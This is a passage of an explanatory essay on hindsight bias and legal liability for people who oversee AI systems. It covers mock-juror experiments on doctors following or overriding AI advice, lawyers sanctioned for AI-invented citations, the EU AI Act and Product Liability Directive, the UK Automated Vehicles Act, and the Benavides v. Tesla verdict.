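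Radiologists are especially exposed to hindsight because their images are kept and can be looked at again. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, a study of lung cancer, cites reports that more than half of newly diagnosed patients had abnormalities detectable on earlier images. These abnormalities are easier to find afterwards because the second reader knows that the patient has cancer and often knows where it is, while the first reader was looking at one scan among many, most of them healthy. The figure therefore does not mean that careless radiologists missed half of all lung cancers.

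*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

Knowing the answer may even change what people see. Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'* describes research on breast radiologists by Hayden Schill and colleagues, who cite evidence that prior information about an image sharpens a viewer's perception of it. PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US health agency, notes that radiologists who know a patient's outcome interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't. If an investigator who already knows about a tumour can see it in a scan, that is therefore weak evidence that the overseer should have seen it.

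### A warning sign in 1,000 cases

Investigators can also make mistakes through arithmetic alone. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and 20 end in harm. A warning sign, such as a low confidence score, appears in 15 of those 20 cases and in 98 of the other 980.

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 15 | 98 | 113 |
| No warning sign | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

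An overseer who sees the sign needs to know how often harm follows it, which is in 15 of 113 cases, or 13 per cent. An investigator starts from the 20 harmful cases and finds that 15 of them, or 75 per cent, had the sign. Both figures are correct, but it is wrong to treat 75 per cent as the chance of harm that the overseer faced.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the connection:

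P(harm | sign) = P(sign | harm) × P(harm) / P(sign) = 0.75 × 0.02 / 0.113 ≈ 0.13.

An investigator who opens only the 20 harmful files cannot do this calculation, because the 98 false warnings are in files that nobody has had a reason to open.

Whether the overseer should have acted on the warning depends on how much acting would have cost. Suppose each harm costs $10,000 and acting always prevents it. Acting on a warning then saves about $1,330 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. An investigator who believes the chance of harm was 75 per cent will think it was worth doing at any cost below $7,500. If acting would have cost between $1,330 and $7,500, he will condemn an overseer who was right not to act.

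But the lower figure does not always excuse her. If she could have checked the case for $200, she should have done so at either probability. A 13 per cent chance of harm is more than six times the average for all cases, and plenty of jobs require people to act on much smaller risks.

### What an AI system's records add

Investigators once had to rely heavily on witnesses to learn what an overseer had in front of her. An AI system can store the input, the output, every alert and the time she clicked "approve", so an investigator can reconstruct much of what was on her screen.

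In Tempe, such records disproved the operator's claim about using Uber's tablet, but they also showed how late the car's alarm sounded, which helped her. Without them, investigators would have had to choose between her account and the company's.

Records also make it easy to pick out the one alert that mattered. An investigator who searches a log for the injured patient's name will find the warning at once, without seeing the other 112 that looked just like it. Fischhoff's 1975 paper quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says her book strongly influenced his work because it showed how hindsight led people to blame a naval commander for missing signals that were "buried in noise".

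The same log can correct this impression because it also contains the other warnings. An investigator can retrieve every alert of that type from the past year and work out what share were followed by harm, which is the 13 per cent figure. The investigator can also check how many other alerts the overseer received in the same hour. This takes more work than finding one alert, and the overseer may have to rely on her employer to do it.

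A log shows what the system displayed, but not what the overseer noticed or thought. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, among other safeguards, that an overseer record her reason when she agrees with the system as well as when she disagrees. A note written before anyone knows the outcome can't contain hindsight. However, an overseer with about a minute per case has little time to write one, and she may paste in the same sentence every time.

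### Little evidence from overseers of AI

Hardly any experiments have tested whether outcome bias affects blame for an AI system's overseer. In a simple test, researchers would describe the same approval to two groups, with a good outcome for one and a bad outcome for the other, and compare how much each group blamed the overseer. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes a study of doctors who followed or rejected an AI's advice, but every scenario in it ended in harm.

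The closest test concerns trust in the machine. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 people a series of picture-recognition tasks. In each task, a person chose an image, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and then rated their trust in the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. The aid was wrong in both cases, so people judged it partly by the outcome.

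The claim that outcome bias affects judgements of AI overseers therefore rests mostly on experiments about doctors, gamblers and city planners. There is no obvious reason why overseers would be exempt, but the effect might be larger or smaller for them because people judging an overseer can also blame the machine or the company behind it.

### How to review a decision more fairly

Warning people about hindsight does little good. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge reminded some of the mock jurors that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of other ways the winter could have gone. Of these jurors, 56 per cent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent of those who did not hear this instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies in which researchers urged people to try harder, rewarded unbiased answers or explained the bias to them, all without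 success.

The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider what was known when a colleague made a decision. The advice is sensible, but these results suggest it won't change much by itself. Some experiments reduced the bias by making people state why things might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to write down such reasons.

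Hiding the outcome from reviewers is more promising. PSNet recommends this for classifying diagnostic mistakes, along with having an independent panel assess the process of care. It could make a large difference, because the people on Kamin and Rachlinski's planning committee, who did not know about the flood, were less than half as likely as those who did to think the operator necessary.

A reviewer who receives a single file will guess that something went wrong, even if the file omits the outcome. Courts have the same problem, because jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident happened. Legal scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the conduct before they learn the outcome, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that a court could keep jurors completely ignorant of the accident.

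An employer can avoid this problem by mixing harmful cases with harmless ones. In the example above, it could remove the endings from all 113 files with the warning sign, give them to a reviewer and ask which cases a careful overseer would have stopped. If the reviewer picks nearly all of them, the overseer fell short in the harmless cases too, although nobody complained about those. If she picks very few, the harm was mostly bad luck. If she picks out the 15 harmful cases, the files must contain some further clue, and the employer then has to establish whether the overseer had time to find it. The support for mixing is indirect, because the experiments on outcome knowledge did not test it.

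Another approach is to ask whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. The investigator should give the case to real colleagues who don't know the outcome rather than imagine their answer, because Fischhoff's students could not set aside what they knew when they guessed other people's views. The deployer can replay the stored screen for these colleagues at its original speed, with the same queue waiting. Otherwise they may spend an hour on a case that the overseer had to decide in 72 seconds.

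Dratsch's mammogram experiment suggests what such a test might show. Even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the supposed AI was wrong, so a radiologist who made the same mistake under similar conditions would have done no worse than most of her peers.

Comparing an overseer with colleagues can show whether the overseer was unusual, but not whether the work was good enough. If every doctor at an insurer signs denials without opening the file, each of them will pass the comparison. When the whole group does badly, the deployer that trained them and set their pace has more to explain than any one of them.

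### When an outcome is good evidence

*Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts are often too quick to ignore outcomes. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. How much it counts depends on how much more likely the outcome is under one side's account of events than under the other's.

The essay's main example is a lawsuit over a police officer who shot a driver. The officer said the man had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon, but a search found none. A majority of the appeal judges held that the jury should not hear the search result, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought the result could help the jury decide what movement the driver had really made and whether to believe the officer, even though it could not show what the officer knew.

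The same reasoning applies to an overseer whose carefulness is in doubt. Suppose careful reviewers miss 40 per cent of an AI's errors, careless ones miss 70 per cent, and one reviewer in ten is careless. If a reviewer misses *n* errors in a row, the probability that she is careless is

0.1 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ).

One miss raises it from 10 to 16 per cent. Four in a row raise it to 51 per cent, if the errors are equally hard to spot and she has an independent chance of catching each one.

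In this calculation, the missed error is the evidence of how careful a reviewer was. Suppose two reviewers miss the same error, and the first reviewer's patient is hurt while another doctor rescues the second's. If investigators already know about both misses, the injury is no further evidence about the first reviewer's care. There may be other reasons to punish her more severely. Baron and Hershey accept that harsher penalties for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, partly because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew.

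They also explain that outcomes are most informative when the judge knows little about what the decision maker knew, especially if that person has a motive to mislead. A court learns less from the outcome when it has a full record of the overseer's screen, the alerts and the time available. If the deployer kept no such record, the outcome may be some of the best evidence the court has about both the deployer and the overseer.

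## Is a professional safer following the AI or overriding it?

A medical AI system's log shows what the system advised and whether the doctor followed the advice. If the patient is harmed, either choice can count against the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

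### What legal scholars expected

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined whether doctors were safer following an AI or overriding it. Malpractice law compares a doctor with the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they went through eight scenarios and concluded that, whatever the AI advised, doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care and injured the patient by doing so.

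On this view, doctors are safest using medical AI to confirm what they already meant to do. If the AI recommends an unusual treatment that would work better, a cautious doctor will refuse it and the patient will lose the benefit.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would judge doctors this way. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In all four versions, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk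 of liability.

| AI recommends | Doctor | Patient receives | Scholars' expectation after harm | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard dose | Not liable | 5.77 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual dose | Probably liable | 3.87 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual dose | Probably liable | 5.09 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard dose | Not liable | 4.55 |

The last two rows contradict the scholars. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose because the AI recommended it fared slightly better than one who gave the usual dose against its advice.

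Among doctors who gave the same dose, participants rated those who agreed with the AI 1.22 points higher, whether the dose was standard (5.77 against 4.55) or unusual (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. Participants gave credit both for agreeing with the AI and for giving the standard dose, which Tobia and colleagues call the "follow both" model, but they gave nearly twice as much for agreeing with the AI.

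Some of that credit may come from participants knowing the outcome. The patient was always harmed, so the AI's advice seemed right if the doctor had rejected it and wrong if the doctor had accepted it. Participants never saw a doctor who overrode the AI and saved the patient, because that patient would have no reason to sue.

### When doctors judge doctors

American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the question. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore gave a cancer story to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court experts. They randomly assigned each person one version of the story and collected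 the answers in 2023 and 2024.

The table includes Tobia's results for comparison. The last two columns are averages calculated from the ratings. The first of these compares doctors who gave the same dose, and the second compares doctors who made the same choice to follow or override the AI's advice.

| Who judged | Accepts standard | Rejects standard | Accepts unusual | Rejects unusual | Gain from the AI's agreement | Gain from the standard dose |
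|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three new groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was unusual, no group reliably rated either choice as more reasonable. The same general pattern therefore seems to hold when medical experts judge.

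The effect was much weaker than in the first experiment, however. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two samples came from different survey companies three years apart, so it is hard to say whether attitudes changed. Nearly all the averages were also above the middle of the scale, so participants usually found the decision at least somewhat defensible. It is unclear whether a half-point difference in these ratings would change who wins a case.

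The physicians were more lenient than either public sample. They also rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that "follow both" describes the physicians best, but the credit physicians gave for the standard dose was small enough to be due to chance. A simpler rule, that only agreeing with the AI matters, fits their answers almost as well. The experiment had only 248 physicians across four versions, too few to tell which rule is right.

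The study also does not show that doctors can reject unusual advice without increasing their legal risk. The researchers treated two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. The physicians' data were compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the advice. The physicians also worked at academic hospitals and may have had little experience of giving evidence in court.

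English courts rely heavily on medical opinion too. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would support what they did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that a group of legal experts thinks the test still applies when a doctor uses AI. If expert witnesses think like the German physicians, agreeing with the AI will help a doctor in England too.

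### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Choosing a chemotherapy dose means choosing between treatments, but a radiologist often only has to decide whether a scan shows an abnormality. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied such cases in a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 participants, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that people held radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found. Bernstein warned that a radiologist in that position could be worse off than if they had missed it without any AI.

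The AI can also protect a radiologist from liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable if the radiologists had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. Jurors who were told the AI's error rates were also less likely to hold radiologists liable.

Giving jurors an AI system's error rates may help, because the file on one injured patient doesn't show the system's false warnings about others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms, so jurors who know this have less reason to condemn a doctor who dismissed one. The model also missed two-thirds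 of sepsis cases, so the lack of an alert should be a poor defence for a doctor who missed the condition too.

In a follow-up published in March 2026, Bernstein's team tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to hospital with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a stroke drug that can make bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

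Half of the participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result. According to the study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 people (74.7 per cent) in the first group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the second.

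Participants may have given credit for the extra look or valued an opinion formed without the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) also notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

A hospital that has radiologists read each scan before and after seeing the AI's advice could lower its legal risk without catching any more bleeds. The first reading gives a court evidence of independent thought, although most participants still decided against the radiologist even with two readings. It protects patients only if radiologists keep to it when they are right. In Schlicker's trial, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help, because doctors gave up correct answers after seeing it.

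### Why a cautious professional may defer

The experiments by Tobia, Tacconelli and Bernstein all ask how people judge a doctor once a patient has come to harm. A doctor who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit also has to consider how likely the harm is. The risk is

P(harm) × P(liable | harm).

Suppose courts hold doctors liable in 40 per cent of cases where they followed the AI and the patient was harmed, and in 60 per cent of cases where they overrode it and the patient was harmed. Suppose also that a patient has a 3 per cent chance of harm if the doctor follows the AI and a 2.5 per cent chance if the doctor overrides it. The doctor's chance of being held liable is then 0.03 × 0.4, or 1.2 per cent, for following the AI and 0.025 × 0.6, or 1.5 per cent, for overriding it. The doctor is therefore more likely to be held liable for overriding the AI, even though doing so is safer for the patient.

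With these invented rates, overriding the AI is legally safer only when it cuts the chance of harm by more than a third. A doctor who is sure that the AI is badly wrong still has good reason to override it. The conflict arises in closer cases, where the doctor has only a modest reason to disagree. If doctors follow the AI in all of those cases, the hospital loses much of the second opinion it pays them for.

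Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, describes the pressure to follow the AI in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. Following a false alarm can also be dangerous. In the brain scan story, a patient with a stroke but no bleeding might have gone without a drug that would have helped.

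Some doctors say they worry about the legal risk of overriding an AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, 21 of 65 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors, who were wary of the legal risk if their judgement differed from the AI's. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor expected patients to sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

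There is less evidence that the worry changes what doctors do. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. The cardiologists in Mahdavi's study often rejected an AI tool's advice, so deference is far from universal. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling some doctors that a court would penalise them for overriding the AI, telling others that it would not, and counting how often each group corrected planted errors.

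When an AI misses a cancer, it may also make radiologists more likely to miss it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they worked without it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the result holds in practice, jurors may be more lenient towards radiologists who agreed with the AI in cases where it made their checking worse.

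### Few medical cases have reached a ruling

Like the general experiments on blame, these studies mostly relied on people who each read a short scenario on their own. Tobia and colleagues suggest that the result might change if participants heard from opposing experts, one in favour of following the AI and one against. Most malpractice claims settle, although lawyers negotiate partly on what they think a jury would do.

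So far, there are few real rulings to correct findings from simulated cases. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) described the case law as sparse, and two years later Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real cases as a reason to use simulated ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. NHS Resolution advises clinicians who use AI that they still owe the patient a duty of care.

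Professional regulators have received few complaints about the use of AI. HSJ, a British health service magazine, found that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. These numbers are too small to show whether regulators are harder on doctors who follow AI or on those who override it.

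### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have ruled much more often on lawyers who use AI. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations, and some lawyers have cited them in filings without checking.

The solicitor in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* relied on 45 case citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools. In June 2025, the High Court in London held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator.

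A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them. Only one had used ChatGPT to add the invented citations, but the other two had also failed to check the filings. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about this risk.

In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He said he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and not known that it could make up cases. The court said a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. It declined to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not spotted the invented quotations either.

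None of these courts accepted reliance on AI as an excuse. A likely reason is that anyone can look up a citation in a few minutes. The answer is available on the day of filing, so a judge can say without hindsight that the lawyer should have found it. The lawyer also usually decides whether to use the chatbot and how long to spend checking its output. A radiologist, by contrast, can look at a scan again and still see nothing, and somebody else controls the queue of scans waiting to be read.

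The comparison between lawyers and doctors is imperfect because sanctions and malpractice proceedings have different purposes. A court that sanctions a lawyer is protecting itself from false information, so it can act even if the client lost nothing. A malpractice claim requires an injured patient, and the court usually hears experts on what a competent doctor would have done. Some of the strictness towards lawyers may therefore come from their duty to the court rather than from how easily they could have checked the AI's output.

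Some medical outputs are as easy to check as a citation. If an AI system attributes a dose to a published guideline, the doctor can open the guideline. If the doctor doesn't, a court could reasonably treat that doctor much like the lawyer in California. The cancer story is harder. Any doctor could see that 4,500 mg was an unusual dose, but none could look up in a reference book whether it was wrong for that patient.

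## How does the law divide liability between overseer, deployer and designer?

The courts that sanctioned lawyers over invented citations had to consider only the people responsible for the filings. But when an AI system injures someone, an overseer, a deployer and a designer may all have contributed, and a court has to decide which of them pays. Most claims rely on negligence, product liability or an employer's liability for its employees. The choice between these can determine how much, if anything, an individual overseer pays.

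### Negligence, defective products and employers

Negligence means harming someone through a lack of reasonable care. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the bill analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). According to Nguyen and colleagues, an American claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury and was closely enough connected to it, and that the claimant suffered a loss.

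Negligence law tends to shift liability towards the overseer. Her duty is easy to show because checking the system is her job, and a log may prove that she approved the wrong output. A victim can also accuse the employer of careless staffing or the designer of careless engineering, but a company's fault is harder to prove, as it was in the Flight 447 case.

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product. In principle it pays even if it took care, although courts judging a design often ask whether a safer one was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. Product liability therefore moves cost towards the designer, who can move some of it back by arguing that the user misused the product or ignored its warnings.

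An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The employee remains liable too, but victims generally prefer to collect from the employer or its insurer, so this rule protects most overseers from paying. It doesn't protect their reputations, because the employer's liability depends on the employee's wrong, which gives a victim who wants the employer's money a reason to prove that the overseer was careless.

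The rule also generally doesn't cover independent contractors. It applies to compensation, not punishment, so it could not have shifted the Tempe operator's probation to Uber. Nor does it apply to American cities under the federal civil rights law that people often use to sue over wrongful arrests. The Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is liable under that law only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. In a case like the one in Fargo, a detective could therefore be held liable even if the city that trained him is not.

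When more than one party is at fault, the victim's compensation also depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while joint and several liability lets the victim collect all the defendants' shares from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury in which the victim and a wealthy defendant are each 1 per cent at fault and a poorer defendant is 98 per cent at fault. The wealthy defendant owes $1,000 under several liability, but the victim can collect $99,000 from it under joint and several liability.

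### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly through duties and fines. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Article 14 sets requirements for the designer, which the Act calls the provider, and Article 26 sets requirements for the deployer.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The designer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

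- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Few laws name a specific psychological bias. But being aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it, just as a warning about hindsight bias did little to reduce it in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors.

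Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. That would address much of what went wrong in Fargo. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from the rule if they consider two checks disproportionate. Even then, the European Commission's *Article 26* bars police from relying solely on a match found in recorded images to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

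Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the designer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the designer's oversight measures. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist, give her authority to reject any output, and still send her 400 scans a shift. A regulator might argue that she lacked the necessary support, but neither article specifies how much support is necessary.

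Six months is also a short time to keep logs. An injured patient may not sue for a year or more, and the overseer may then need the logs to show how many false warnings she had received before the real one. Other laws can require longer storage, and employers can choose it.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, is now 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

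A designer or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The fines do not compensate anyone. They do not apply to an employee who oversees a system for her employer, because she is not a deployer. But a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system in her own practice is both deployer and overseer, so the duties in Article 26 apply to her.

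### Who compensates victims in the EU

The most important change for compensation is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a designer cannot avoid liability by arguing that code is not a product.

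A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. But if the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a claimant might argue that a system broke such a rule because nobody could effectively oversee it.

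Another provision, which matters even more for overseers, requires the designer to compensate the victim in full even when a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the injury. The designer can try to recover part of the money from the other person under national law. But an overseer's inattention doesn't reduce what the designer owes the victim; only the victim's own fault can.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so someone who only loses a job offer or a loan because of a faulty system has to rely on another law.

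In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty led to the system's harmful output. A deployer that failed to monitor a system as instructed could have faced this presumption.

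In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that a deployer or overseer was careless. A victim who has trouble proving what happened inside an AI system now gets more help from EU law against its designer than against the employer that used it.

### Who is driving in Britain

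Britain has gone furthest in protecting an overseer from prosecution. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits in a position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

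Responsibility shifts to a company. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which answers for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules or suspend its authorisation. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that false safety information can lead to criminal liability if someone dies or is seriously injured.

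The user-in-charge, the person in the driving seat, keeps other duties. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a transport safety group, lists maintenance, roadworthiness and taking back control after a transition demand, an alert that gives her a set time to take over. Once she takes control, she is the driver again. If she does not respond in time, she loses her protection and the law holds her responsible for the driving anyway.

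How well the Act protects her therefore depends heavily on how long that period lasts and how clearly the alert reaches her. A one-second period would be close to the Autopilot crashes that Crootof and colleagues describe, in which control returned just before impact. In December 2025 the government asked for evidence on the subject in the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. One idea it raised was a minimum interval for the demand, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*.

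No private driver benefits from this protection yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The protection will cover only vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. A driver whose car only assists with steering and speed will remain responsible at all times.

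### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on this question arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

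McGee settled with the victims separately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

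The two compensation figures are already Tesla's share. Dividing them by 0.33 gives the full loss.

| | Full loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | About $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | About $129 million | About $86.4 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | – | $200 million |
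| Total | – | About $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

Florida uses several liability in most negligence and product cases, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share. The jury assigned McGee, the overseer, twice as much blame as Tesla, the designer, which fits the mock-juror studies. Tesla's total is still nearly three times McGee's share because it includes punitive damages.

The victims used McGee's inattention as evidence against Tesla. They said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and braked for hazards outside its lane. All three measures protect against an overseer's mistakes. By the victims' argument, a designer that knows drivers will stop paying attention has a duty to plan for it.

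*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under a Florida statute, a court must judge the design by what engineers knew when the company made the car.

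In their brief, the groups argue that Tesla passes both tests. They claim that in 2019 these three features were not industry custom, no car on the market could have prevented the crash, and braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused other collisions. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The groups warn that manufacturers will stop offering new safety features if they have to pay for such obvious human error.

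This is partly a complaint about hindsight, but the danger was known before McGee's crash. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers limit their driving systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. The fact that other cars lacked similar features shows what was customary, but a whole industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution.

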